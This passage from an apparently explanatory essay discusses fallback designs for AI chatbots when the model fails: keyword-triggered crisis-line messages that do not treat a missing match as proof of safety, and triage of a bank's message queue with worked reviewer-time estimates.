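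The argument is right about fallbacks that treat a message without a keyword as safe. With such a fallback, the gate's recall drops from 90% to 60% during an outage and nobody notices. But the software can still use a keyword match to trigger help without taking the absence of a match as proof of safety.

Another chatbot's documentation, *crisis safety 988 reliability*, describes a fallback of this kind. If the model call fails and a recent message matches a crisis pattern, the user sees the number of the 988 crisis line instead of "Sorry, something went wrong". A fallback like this can miss people. The documentation reports gaps in a separate list of crisis patterns, which misses a bereaved person who writes "I want to be with him" because it also requires the word "soon". But anyone the fallback missed would see the ordinary error message, as every OpenCouch user would.

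The bank could also use the rules to sort a queue. Suppose its model fails for an hour, during which 417 messages arrive, about four of them sensitive. Sending all 417 to people would be safest, but at ten minutes each they would take about 70 hours of work, or almost 24 hours for each of three reviewers.

At the error rates above, the rules would flag about seven of the 417 messages, including two or three of the sensitive ones. Three reviewers could deal with those in under half an hour. The agent would not answer the other 410 until the model was working again and had checked them. Meanwhile, those customers would see a delay notice and a phone number for reporting stolen cards.
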